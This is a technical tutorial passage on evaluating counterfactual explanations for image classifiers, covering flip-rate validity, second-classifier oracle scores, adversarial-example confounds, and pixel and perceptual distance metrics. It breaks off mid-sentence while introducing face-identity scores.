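# How to evaluate counterfactual explanations for deep networks

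## What a counterfactual explanation is and what an evaluation must show

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input to a machine-learning model would have to change for the model to give a different answer. For an image classifier, the explanation is an altered copy of the image that the model puts in another class. People who build or audit deep networks use these copies to find out which visible features a network responds to. This is hard to tell by inspecting the network itself, which may have millions of interacting parameters.

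Suppose a network that classifies faces as "blond" or "non-blond" labels a photograph of a fair-haired woman "blond". A counterfactual might show the same woman, in the same pose and light, with dark brown hair, and the network now labels her "non-blond". The unaltered photograph is the original, the network is the explained model, and "non-blond" is the target class. This counterfactual is reassuring, since the network should respond to hair colour. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann et al., 2025) reports counterfactuals for a similar classifier that added a beard, as well as ones that darkened the hair. That classifier had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Presumably few of the blond people in its training photographs were men.

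*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. Its standard example is a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused her at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted her at £45,000. She can use this to understand the decision, contest it or work towards a better one. The paper takes the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy, which means that the explanation should pick an alternative that departs as little as possible from the facts.

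### The optimisation problem

The standard formulation turns this idea into a search. In the notation that Zeid and Bender (2026) use in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, the counterfactual $x'$ for an original $x$ is

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $f$ is the explained model, $y'$ the target class, $d$ a distance between two images, and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of plausible inputs, known as the data manifold. The counterfactual is the image closest to the original among all plausible images that the model assigns to the target class.

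The condition $f(x') = y'$ ties the explanation to one model and one alternative answer. The model's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. When there are more than two classes, someone has to choose the alternative, and the choice affects the result. For example, a brown horse needs stripes to become a zebra but quite different changes to become a camel. Many methods replace the strict condition with a penalty. Wachter and colleagues minimise $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$, where the first term penalises outputs far from the target, and they raise the weight $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. This kind of search can fail to reach the target class, so an evaluator has to count how often it succeeded.

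The distance $d$ keeps irrelevant changes out. Replacing the blond woman with a photograph of a dark-haired stranger would also flip the prediction, but the nose, the clothes and the background would change too, and nobody could tell which change mattered. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives an example about a loan application. If an applicant sees the closest counterfactual with her gender changed as well, she will think her gender was a cause of the refusal, even if the model ignores it.

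The choice of distance changes the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the inputs that would bring each prediction to the average. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, squared distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of −1.6 and an almost unchanged exam score. Grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens, so even an extreme change in grades counted as small. When they scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the same student's counterfactual had a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

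The third part of the formulation, the requirement $x' \in \mathcal{M}$, excludes inputs that could not occur, such as a grade average of −1.6. For a table of student records, a few rules about permitted values exclude many of these inputs. Nobody can write down such rules for photographs, so most recent methods use a generative model instead, a network that has learned to produce images resembling its training data. In practice, these methods treat an image as plausible if the generator can produce it.

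### Adversarial examples meet the bare definition

Without the plausibility requirement, the formulation also describes adversarial examples. DeepFool, a method for attacking image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". In deep image networks, that change is usually a faint scatter of pixel adjustments that people can barely see. For the face classifier, the method would produce a second photograph that looks identical to the original photograph of a blond woman but is labelled "non-blond". A viewer would learn nothing from the second photograph, even though it has the target class and is closer to the original than any picture with darker hair could be.

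Freiesleben explains why the search so often lands there. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, and real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible combinations. Photographs from different classes lie far apart in that space, but the network assigns one of its few labels to every point, including regions where it has seen no training data and its labels are unreliable. The nearest point with a different label is therefore likely to lie in one of those regions. The problem is much milder for a loan application, which has only a handful of variables, each with a meaning.

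Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in kind. Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in semantics, meaning whether the altered quantities mean anything to people. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) support the formal claim in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can be otherwise. Freiesleben objects with a thought experiment about a digit classifier that is always right. It still has counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it is a 9, but it has no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies anything. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a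 counterfactual need not be.

That criterion doesn't suit shortcuts well. If the woman with the added beard still has blond hair, the label "non-blond" is wrong, and a picture close enough to the original would count as adversarial on Freiesleben's definition. Yet it may be the most useful picture in the set because it exposes a shortcut. For judging explanations, it is better to call an input adversarial only when the change means nothing to a person. Such an input may still reveal something real about the model. Freiesleben cites 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues, who traced adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people don't use. An adversarial example still fails as an explanation, because a viewer cannot see what changed.

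Using a generative model does not remove the problem. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial examples also exist among plausible images and that a powerful generator can produce them. Browne and Swift had argued that no choice of distance would separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Zaher and colleagues dispute this, and measure distance through the internal features of networks trained to resist adversarial changes. Whoever is right, an evaluator still has to check separately that a generated flip is meaningful, for instance with a second classifier.

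### How methods make the images

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) places methods along a spectrum. At one end is direct gradient search, which computes how each pixel affects the objective and adjusts all the pixels accordingly. The changes are small and tend to look unrealistic. In the middle, an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) guides the search towards typical members of the target class, though in the paper's experiments the results mostly looked no better than those of direct search. At the other end, a generative model produces the whole image, which looks more realistic but differs more from the original. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), generative adversarial networks are often unstable to train and variational autoencoders tend to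 produce blurry images. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step, have now largely displaced both of these older generators. A method such as DiME adds noise to the original image and has the diffusion model remove it, while gradients from the explained model push each step towards the target class and further terms keep the image close to the original.

Newer work mostly aims to speed up the method and confine the edit to the relevant region. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) restricts each step to the pixels that most affect the classifier's output. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies flow matching, a relative of diffusion, to a compressed representation of the image and reports a 58-fold speed-up over DiME. Zeid and Bender use large pretrained generators, so they don't need to train one for each dataset.

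Pixel search has a built-in advantage on distance and generators have one on realism, so ranking methods by either score alone may show little more than which family each belongs to. The methods being compared should also all explain the same model. Hvilshøj and colleagues caution that their results may partly reflect differences between networks, because their generative method explains a different classifier from the other two methods.

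### Three claims and the evidence for each

An evaluation can support three different claims, which papers often conflate: that the outputs are well-formed counterfactuals, that people who see them understand the model better, and that someone can use them to find and fix a fault.

Computation can largely establish whether the outputs are well formed, because the question is about images and a model. The evaluator checks how many predictions flip, how much each image changed and how realistic the results look. Guo and colleagues follow a typical current protocol, with scores for validity, realism, similarity, sparsity, consistency of the decision and diversity, none of which involves human participants. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that several common metrics give good scores to tiny adversarial-like changes, so a single score is not enough even to show that the outputs are well formed.

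Showing that explanations improve people's understanding requires a user study, an experiment in which people see explanations and researchers measure their judgements or performance. Participants might predict the model's answers on new images or say which feature it depends on. Their results mean little without a comparison group that saw no explanation or a different kind. Participants who find the images pleasant or convincing do not necessarily understand the model better, since people can be convinced of something false. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) argues that the field uses computed scores in place of psychological tests without having shown that they are valid substitutes. Only about a fifth of the 100 methods surveyed in the paper had been tested with users.

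Testing the claim about repair requires an intervention. Researchers take a model with a known fault, have a person or a program correct it using the counterfactuals, and measure the corrected model on data where the shortcut no longer helps. Bender and colleagues did this with tissue images in which the hospital of origin predicted the diagnosis, and found that the method with the higher flip rate was worse for repair. They measured Gain, the share of the remaining error that the correction removes. Counterfactuals from DiME flipped 93 per cent of predictions, but correction with them made the model slightly worse, with a Gain of −3.8 per cent. Bender and colleagues' own method flipped only 53 per cent and achieved a Gain of 22 per cent.

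An explanation can also help repair a model without helping a person understand it. The user in that experiment was a program with access to the correct answers, and Bender and colleagues describe the set-up as a simulation of a human study. The experiment shows that the images contained information that a user who always knew the correct answer could use, but it leaves open whether a pathologist would notice the same thing. Conversely, a person may understand exactly what is wrong with a model but have no data to fix it.

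### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

Bender and colleagues took their criteria for a good explanation from Swartout and Moore's 1993 work on expert systems, which are programs that reason from knowledge supplied by specialists. Two of Swartout and Moore's five criteria concern how much work it takes to build and run the explainer. Bender and colleagues apply the other three to images.

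Fidelity, often called faithfulness in work on neural networks, means that the explanation describes what the model really does. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) wanted to build fidelity into expert systems by having the program compose its explanations from the same knowledge it used to solve problems, never from prewritten text. Image counterfactuals seldom have that safeguard, because a separate generator usually draws them and may introduce changes that reflect its own training. For example, a generator trained on few images of beards with long hair may shorten the hair while adding a beard, and a viewer may then conclude that the classifier uses hair length. Fidelity therefore needs to be tested. Bender and colleagues require that the change be plausible in practice and that the model respond to it strongly, as part of a broad pattern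 in its behaviour rather than a local quirk. They prefer a poor-looking image that reveals the right feature to a beautiful one that does not.

An explanation is understandable if its intended reader can understand it. For images, Bender and colleagues interpret this as changing few features, and ones that a person would recognise. This can conflict with minimising distance. When a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest change that flips the prediction may be a faint adjustment to unrelated pixels, but a clear change to the mouth is easier to understand. They measure understandability by how concentrated the change is across attributes, such as the 40 in a standard set of face images. A high score is therefore evidence that the output is well formed, but it does not establish whether anyone understood it.

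Sufficiency means that the explanation gives enough information to act on. One counterfactual per image is often too little, because a developer who saw only the darkened hair would conclude that the face classifier was sound. Bender and colleagues therefore ask for several distinct counterfactuals for each image and measure how much they differ. Wachter and colleagues had noted in their discussion of discrimination that a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

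## Checking that the prediction changes

Validity, also called the flip rate, is the share of counterfactuals to which the explained model gives the target class. To compute it, an evaluator makes a counterfactual $x'_i$ for each of $N$ originals, runs the explained model $f$ on all of them and counts the successes:

$$\text{validity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x'_i) = y'_i\right]$$

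Here $y'_i$ is the target class for the $i$-th original, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the method produces nothing for an original, that original stays in $N$ and counts as a failure. Otherwise a method could improve its score by skipping hard images. $N$ should exclude originals that $f$ already puts in the target class, since a method could return them unchanged and still succeed.

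The flip rate also depends on the number of attempts. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) give every method two attempts per original and score the one with the higher target-class confidence, so their flip rates are not comparable with those from a single attempt.

### Any other class or the target class

Papers differ in which prediction changes they count. Hvilshøj and colleagues describe "target-class validity" as the share of counterfactuals that reach the target class, but their formula counts any change of class. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which explains a privacy classifier for images, explicitly counts any change of class.

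The definitions coincide when there are two classes, but can give very different results when there are many. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, made counterfactuals for several networks that sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They reported the share that reached the target class separately from the share that stayed in the original class. For SimCLR, a network that learns its features without labels, 45 per cent reached the target and almost none stayed in the original class. More than half therefore landed in a third class, and the looser definition, which counts any change of class, would have put validity close to 100 per cent. But an image classified as a jaguar doesn't explain why the original was classified as a cheetah rather than a leopard.

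### How confident the model has to be

A network usually outputs a confidence for each class and predicts the class with the highest confidence. In a two-class problem, a face that gets 0.51 for "non-blond" therefore counts as much as one that gets 0.99. An evaluator can set a stricter threshold, or report the average confidence in the new class alongside validity, as *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* proposes. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) reports image quality for all counterfactuals that flipped the prediction, and separately for those whose probability for the attribute is above 0.9 or below 0.1.

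The effect of the threshold depends on when a method stops. The method of Bender and colleagues checks the prediction after every step and can stop once it has flipped, whereas ACE, an older diffusion-based method, typically runs for a fixed number of steps. Under a stricter threshold, a method that stops early may miss flips that it would have achieved with a few more steps. A fair comparison uses one threshold, fixed in advance, as the target for every method.

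A change to an image can produce high confidence in the target class without being meaningful. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) defines a counterfactual as the image with the highest target-class confidence within a fixed budget of change. According to the paper, this search tends to produce adversarial examples for ordinarily trained networks, so robustness to them is a precondition for this kind of explanation.

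### Why a flip is not enough

The validity formula doesn't measure what changed in the image, so an adversarial copy of the blond woman's photograph counts the same as one that shows her with dark hair. Nearly the same procedure can produce both. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) introduced ACE, which starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to filter out the meaningless changes. The attack is designed to produce the same flip in the prediction with or without the filter.

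One check that takes little compute and no additional network is to blur each counterfactual slightly and measure validity again, as *Looking in the mirror* (2025) does. Blurring tends to destroy faint pixel patterns, so a large drop in validity suggests that the flips were adversarial. But blurring also removes fine details that a classifier may legitimately use, such as wrinkles for an age classifier, so a drop can occur even when the flips were not adversarial. The check can also miss smooth, large-scale adversarial patterns, which blurring leaves mostly intact.

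### Adding a second classifier

The more common remedy is to run the counterfactuals through a second classifier, $g$. Hvilshøj and colleagues base it on the assumption that tiny adversarial changes are highly specific to one model. If that is right, a pattern that exploits a quirk of $f$ should have little effect on $g$, while darker hair should affect both.

Their oracle score is the share of counterfactuals on which the two classifiers agree, $f(x') = g(x')$. For $g$ they used the same architecture as the convolutional network they were explaining, but started training from different random weights. Väth and colleagues consider the score unsuitable because it counts agreement on any class. A method that returned every original unchanged would score very well, since both classifiers would agree on the original class. Hvilshøj and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the score only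 on images whose predicted class changed, but anyone who applies the formula to all the images will still have it.

Väth and colleagues prefer oracle target accuracy, the share of all counterfactuals that $g$ puts in the target class. But the formula leaves out $f$, so a counterfactual can count as a success even if $f$ does not put it in the target class. As a control, they included a network with random weights, which put none of its own counterfactuals in the target class. Yet the trained networks that served as judges (all but SimCLR) put between 14 and 23 per cent of those images there. This happened because a separate robust classifier (one trained to resist adversarial changes) was also guiding the generator, and had introduced the target class into the images. The score should therefore be reported alongside validity, as Väth and colleagues recommend.

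They also replace the single second classifier with a committee of existing ImageNet networks with different architectures, because any one network makes mistakes. They reported each member's result separately, which reveals disagreements that a combined vote would hide. These disagreements can be large. Of the counterfactuals made to explain one network, a committee member with similarly high accuracy put 64 per cent in the target class, while the robust classifier put only 30 per cent there.

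Bender and colleagues count repeated flips directly. Their non-adversarial rate is the share of flips that the second classifier repeats:

$$\text{NA} = \frac{\text{flips that } g \text{ repeats}}{\text{flips of } f}$$

The non-adversarial flip rate, in the form that Bender, Kunz and colleagues give it, has the same numerator but divides by all the originals:

$$\text{NAFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x'_i) = y'_i\right]\cdot \mathbb{1}\left[g(x'_i) = y'_i\right]$$

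Suppose a method makes one counterfactual for each of 100 originals in a two-class problem. The explained model's prediction flips for 90 of the counterfactuals, and the second classifier's prediction also flips for 60 of those. Of the ten that did not flip the explained model's prediction, the second classifier leaves eight in the original class and puts two in the target class.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
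|---|---|---|
| Validity | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Non-adversarial rate | 60 of 90 | 67% |
| Non-adversarial flip rate | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Oracle score on flips only | 60 of 90 | 67% |
| Oracle score on all images | (60 + 8) of 100 | 68% |
| Oracle target accuracy | (60 + 2) of 100 | 62% |

The non-adversarial flip rate is the product of the first two scores, 0.90 × 0.67. The non-adversarial rate can mislead on its own because it ignores the originals on which the method failed. In one of Bender and colleagues' experiments, ACE had a perfect non-adversarial rate but flipped only 3.4 per cent of the images. The non-adversarial flip rate is low for such a method, but a value of 60 per cent could mean that, out of 100 images, 60 flipped and all of those flips repeated, or that all 100 flipped and 40 of the flips did not repeat. It is best to report validity alongside both rates.

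These formulas check only whether $g$ assigns the counterfactual to the target class. If $g$ also assigned the original to that class, its prediction did not change, so evaluators should exclude originals that the two classifiers label differently. They should also report $g$'s error rate on unaltered photographs. If $g$ misclassifies a tenth of genuine target-class photographs, even perfect counterfactuals will probably score below 100 per cent.

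A similar-looking score in medical imaging serves a different purpose. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) ask what a radiograph would look like if the patient were older or of the other sex. They use classifiers to check that the requested attribute changed and the others did not. This check does not involve a model whose decisions are being explained, so a high score means that the image shows the requested attribute but does not help explain why a diagnostic network made its decision.

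### The choice of second classifier

Bender and colleagues test their method on a synthetic dataset of images, each showing a small square on a plain background. The class depends on the square's brightness. In the training images, the background's brightness also matches the class almost always, and the background covers far more pixels, so the network learns to use the background. A faithful counterfactual for this network changes the background and leaves the square unchanged.

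Now suppose that the second classifier is trained on balanced data, in which square and background vary independently. It learns to use the square, so it keeps the original class because the square has not changed. A set of perfect explanations would therefore have a non-adversarial rate close to zero. A method that also changed the square would score better, even though it would misrepresent the network.

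Bender and colleagues avoid this by distilling the second classifier from the explained model. They train a new network, from different starting weights, to reproduce the explained model's outputs instead of the dataset's labels. If the explained model detects the background, the new network probably will too, and its prediction will then flip as well. But on images where square and background nearly always agree, the new network could match the explained model's outputs using either cue. The evaluator can check which cue it uses by comparing the two networks on images where the cues conflict.

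A network with the same training data but new starting weights, like the one Hvilshøj and colleagues used, falls in between. It will often learn the same shortcut because the shortcut is in the data, but it need not agree with the explained model. A committee of networks with other architectures and training methods is even less likely to agree with it. Väth and colleagues therefore warn against blaming the explanation method when oracle target accuracy is low. They take the low values as evidence that most of the explained networks rely on features that do not determine the class, which a user would want to know. However, a poor explanation method can also produce low values.

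When a counterfactual is used to audit a model, that model's own prediction must take priority. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the most informative counterfactual is an image close to the original that the classifier assigns to the target class, even if a more realistic one exists. A second classifier can give reason to doubt a flip, but its disagreement alone shouldn't be enough to reject the counterfactual.

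Rodríguez and colleagues instead count an explanation as successful when the two classifiers *disagree*. They wanted to find biases, and considered it trivial to explain a smile classifier by adding a smile. Their second classifier was based on a face-recognition network that had learned a different task from about ten times as much data, so it was less likely to share the explained model's biases. If only the explained model's prediction changes, the explanation may have exposed a shortcut. In the example above, they would be interested in the 30 images that did not also flip the second classifier's prediction, provided that those images stayed close to their originals.

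Disagreement is also ambiguous, because either an adversarial example or a shortcut can produce it. Comparing the explained model with two other classifiers, one distilled from it and one trained on balanced data, narrows the possibilities. If both repeat a flip, the image probably shows a real change of class. If only the distilled classifier does, a shortcut is the likely explanation. If neither does, the flip is most likely specific to the explained model's weights. Balanced data are often unavailable, however, since a developer who had them might have used them to train the original model.

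The second classifier should not be used to generate the images. In Väth and colleagues' study, the robust classifier that guided the generator was also a member of the committee. Bender and colleagues use one distilled copy of the explained model to search for counterfactuals and another to compute the non-adversarial rate. The copies differ in training and starting weights, but this setup could still favour their method over competitors that never used such a copy.

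Even small differences in how the second classifier is trained can change the oracle score. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same images of handwritten digits with two such classifiers, trained on differently scaled pixel values, and one method's score fell from 73 to 48 per cent. The three methods kept their order, which suggests that rankings within a study are more reliable than comparisons of scores across papers.

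### Patterns that transfer between networks

All of these scores depend on the assumption that a meaningless change works on only one network, but some work on many. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on the explained model might also fool the second classifier and earn a good score. Bender, Kunz and colleagues state outright that a universal adversarial pattern, one that fools every classifier trained on the same data, passes both the non-adversarial rate and the non-adversarial flip rate.

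Experiments give good reason to expect such patterns. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) trained new classifiers on counterfactuals labelled with their target classes, labels that the paper calls incorrect. The new classifiers still sorted unaltered images correctly, as earlier work had found with adversarial examples. If the changes were noise that only the first network responded to, a new network could hardly have learned anything about real images from them. This result fits the account of adversarial examples by Ilyas and colleagues. Two networks that learn from the same data can both pick up the predictive patterns they described.

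This makes the second classifier harder to choose. Distillation makes it more similar to the explained model so that it will respond to the same shortcuts, but the more similar the two are, the more meaningless weaknesses they are likely to share. A less similar network is likely to share fewer of these weaknesses but is more likely to reject a correct explanation, so no choice of classifier eliminates both errors.

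A visible change may also flip the prediction without explaining much. Bender, Kunz and colleagues point out that a method could achieve a perfect non-adversarial flip rate by returning the same typical picture of the target class for every original. They also drew sixteen originals at random and printed every attempt by every method, including the failures. The method from Bender and colleagues' earlier paper flipped predictions reliably, but often by adding masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face, a flaw that its high non-adversarial flip rate did not reveal. An unfiltered random sample takes little effort and belongs in any evaluation. Bender, Kunz and colleagues give it more weight than the computed scores, and give even more weight to whether the counterfactuals help repair the model.

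### Models that predict a number

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a person's age, so there is no class to flip. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) replace the target class with a reference value. They ask what would make the model predict an age of 80 for a young face, or 10 for an old one. They rescale ages to run from 0 to 1 and stop the search when the prediction is within 0.05 of the reference value, a tolerance similar to the model's ordinary error. An evaluator could define validity as the share of images for which the prediction gets this close.

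In place of the oracle score they use "Oracle MAE", the average absolute difference between the predictions of the explained regressor $r$ and a second regressor $o$:

$$\text{Oracle MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| r(x'_i) - o(x'_i) \right|$$

A lower score is better. If the explained model puts an altered face at 78 and the second model puts it at 35, most of the apparent ageing is specific to the explained model. Ha and Bender had trained only the final layer of the explained regressor, on top of an existing network, so they retrained every layer of the second one to make shared weaknesses less likely. The score has the same defect as the oracle score on all images, because two good regressors will agree about an unaltered photograph. The distance between the second regressor's prediction and the reference value $\tilde{y}_i$, written $|o(x'_i) - \tilde{y}_i|$, would reveal this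 and is just as easy to compute.

Ha and Bender also tested one explanation without the second regressor. Their counterfactuals often added glasses to raise the model's age prediction for a young person. They used a separate image editor to add glasses to people in other validation photographs, then ran the explained model on the edited images. The predicted age rose by seven years on average. A hidden pattern from the original counterfactuals could not have caused this rise, because a different generator with no access to the age model produced the new images. The same test works for classifiers whenever a person can name the feature that a counterfactual seems to have changed.

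## Measuring the size of the change: proximity and sparsity

A viewer can tell which change mattered to the model only if little else in the picture changed. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original, and sparsity is how few pixels, features or attributes changed. A counterfactual can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Brightening a whole photograph very slightly keeps it close to the original, even though every pixel changes. Blacking out one eye changes few pixels, but changes them a lot.

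### Distances between pixels

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which give its amounts of red, green and blue. Let $x_i$ be one of these numbers in the original and $x'_i$ the same number in the counterfactual. The simplest measures are

$$L_0 = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[x_i \neq x'_i], \qquad L_1 = \sum_i |x_i - x'_i|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

$L_0$ is the number of values that changed, so it measures sparsity. $L_1$ and $L_2$ measure proximity. $L_1$ is the total amount of change, and $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two lists. Because $L_2$ squares each difference, a few large changes give a higher $L_2$ than many small ones with the same total. Hvilshøj and colleagues call the sum of $L_1$ and $L_2$ the elastic net distance.

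Three edits to one image show how these measures behave. The image is 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers. With three color channels, it has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1.

- Edit A shifts every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Nobody would notice it.
- Edit B changes every value in a patch of 40 by 40 pixels by 0.5. The patch covers about 3 per cent of the picture and is easy to see.
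- Edit C turns one black pixel white.

| Edit | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invisible shift | 150,528 | 590 | 1.52 | 592 |
| B: readable patch | 4,800 | 2,400 | 34.6 | 2,435 |
| C: single dot | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 4.7 |

Lower is better in every column. The invisible shift has about a quarter of the readable patch's $L_1$ distance and less than a twentieth of its $L_2$ distance. The single dot scores lower than the patch on all three basic measures. Yet a viewer could learn something only from the patch, which might, for instance, turn a closed mouth into a smile. If all three edits flipped the prediction, ranking them by distance would put the only useful one last. The elastic net distance doesn't help, because $L_1$ makes up more than 98 per cent of it for edits A and B.

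Hvilshøj and colleagues found the same problem in real counterfactuals. They show a handwritten 7 with two altered versions, both meant to become a 9. The version that still looks like a 7 has an elastic net distance about ten times better than the version that looks like a 9.

All of these distances depend on the units. If the values ran from 0 to 255, $L_1$ and $L_2$ would be 255 times as large. Doubling the width and height of an image multiplies $L_0$ and $L_1$ by about four, and $L_2$ by about two, for the same visible edit. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports an average $L_1$ of 6,733 in one test on 512 by 512 pixel images. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would be an average change per value of less than 1 per cent of the range, but a reader needs to know the scale to work this out.

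In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by dividing $L_1$ by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1, so that an unaltered image scores 1. Their counterfactuals are altered video game screens on which a game-playing program would choose a different move. Their scale is easier to read, but it puts the scores in a narrow range. Edits A, B and C would score 0.996, 0.984 and 0.99998, and every average they report lies between 0.992 and 0.998.

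The average distance also depends on which images are included. Hvilshøj and colleagues compute distances only for counterfactuals that changed the predicted class, which is sensible because an unaltered copy has a distance of zero and explains nothing. But this makes a method that succeeds only on originals close to the decision boundary look better than one that also succeeds on harder images. It is fairer to compare methods only on the originals for which all of them succeeded, and to report each method's validity alongside the distances.

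### Why pixel counts need a threshold

A method that searches directly over pixels can leave most of them unchanged. A generator usually cannot, because it turns the original into a compressed code or into noise and then regenerates the whole image. The new image differs slightly from the original almost everywhere, including places the method was not meant to change. One common procedure, DDIM inversion, runs a diffusion model backwards from the image to noise and then forwards again. According to Bender, Kunz and colleagues, its errors appear as smoothing and a loss of fine detail.

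Huber and colleagues' results show how tiny changes can raise $L_0$, which they compute by counting every value that differs at all. An earlier generator, CSE, changed about two-thirds of the values in Pacman screens, although the average change across all values was less than 1 per cent of the range. The values that changed did so by an average of about 3 steps out of 255. Some of that total presumably came from visible edits, such as moving a ghost, so most of the other changes were probably even smaller.

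The usual remedy is to count only the changes larger than some threshold $\tau$:

$$L_0^{\tau} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\,|x_i - x'_i| > \tau\,\right]$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, the counts for edits B and C stay at 4,800 and 3, but the count for edit A drops from 150,528 to zero. The threshold therefore removes an unfair penalty on generators, but it also gives a perfect score to a faint adversarial pattern. Evaluators should state the threshold and read the count together with a check for adversarial flips, such as running the edited image through a second classifier. One way to choose $\tau$ is to pass images through each generator without requesting a change, measure how far the values drift, and set one threshold above that drift for all methods.

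Some methods avoid the drift by restoring the background. Luu and colleagues first use a heatmap to mark the region that matters most for the original class, and allow edits only there. They then run 500 optimisation steps on each image to make the generator reproduce everything else. The background of their finished counterfactuals still had a small average error, but they judged that it looked unchanged.

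ACE instead uses an inpainting step, which restores the original pixels outside the most altered regions. In *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) compared one version of ACE with and without this step on a smile classifier. The step reduced the average number of facial attributes that changed from 2.33 to 1.56. A good sparsity score may therefore result more from this clean-up than from the search for a counterfactual. Bender and colleagues warn that restoring pixels only at the end can spoil other properties of the counterfactual, so their method restores them at every step. For the same reason, an evaluator should compute validity on the image after any restoration.

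### Comparing what networks extract from the images

Pixel distances don't reflect what an image shows. If a face moves one pixel to the left, many pixel values change although the picture looks the same. Several measures therefore compare the features that a trained network extracts from the original and counterfactual images.

The best known is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). Its purpose is to approximate how different two images look to a person. It compares the network's activations at several layers:

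$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left( \phi^l_{hw}(x) - \phi^l_{hw}(x') \right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi^l_{hw}(x)$ is the list of activations at position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights $w_l$ determine how much each type of feature counts. They were fitted to people's judgements about which of two distorted image patches looked more like a reference patch. LPIPS is a distance, despite the word "similarity" in its full name, so a lower score means the images are more alike.

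Its main weakness is that it measures how different the images look, whether or not the difference matters to the explained model. A new hairstyle and a new background may get similar scores, although only one of them explains the prediction. An adversarial change that people can't see may also get a very good score. Scores also depend on scaling and on the network used to compute them. In *Looking in the mirror*, which uses the small network SqueezeNet, they range from 0.06 to 0.33 for handwritten digits and from about 2 to 32 for blood cells. The blood cell scores are presumably on a different scale, so only comparisons within one dataset make sense.

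Self-supervised feature similarity, usually written $S^3$, compares the overall content of two images. It is the cosine similarity between their feature lists, $s(x)$ and $s(x')$, from a network called SimSiam that learned from images without labels:

$$S^3(x, x') = \frac{s(x) \cdot s(x')}{\lVert s(x) \rVert \, \lVert s(x') \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Jeanneret and colleagues used $S^3$ on photographs taken from cars, with a classifier that decides whether to stop or move forward. Their method, TIME, which edits images with a text-to-image generator, scored 0.77, and they confirmed that it had altered most of each scene. ACE scored above 0.99 because it mainly made small edits, such as changing red traffic lights. ACE's score also shows the weakness of $S^3$. Because $S^3$ summarises the whole image in one number, a small change that decides the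 outcome hardly affects it. SimSiam also learns by matching cropped and recoloured copies of the same photograph, which may make its features less sensitive to colour. That would be a serious drawback for a classifier that depends on hair colour.

For faces, evaluators often want to know whether the counterfactual still shows the same person. They use a face-recognition network, which turns each face into a list of features $v(x)$, and compute two scores:

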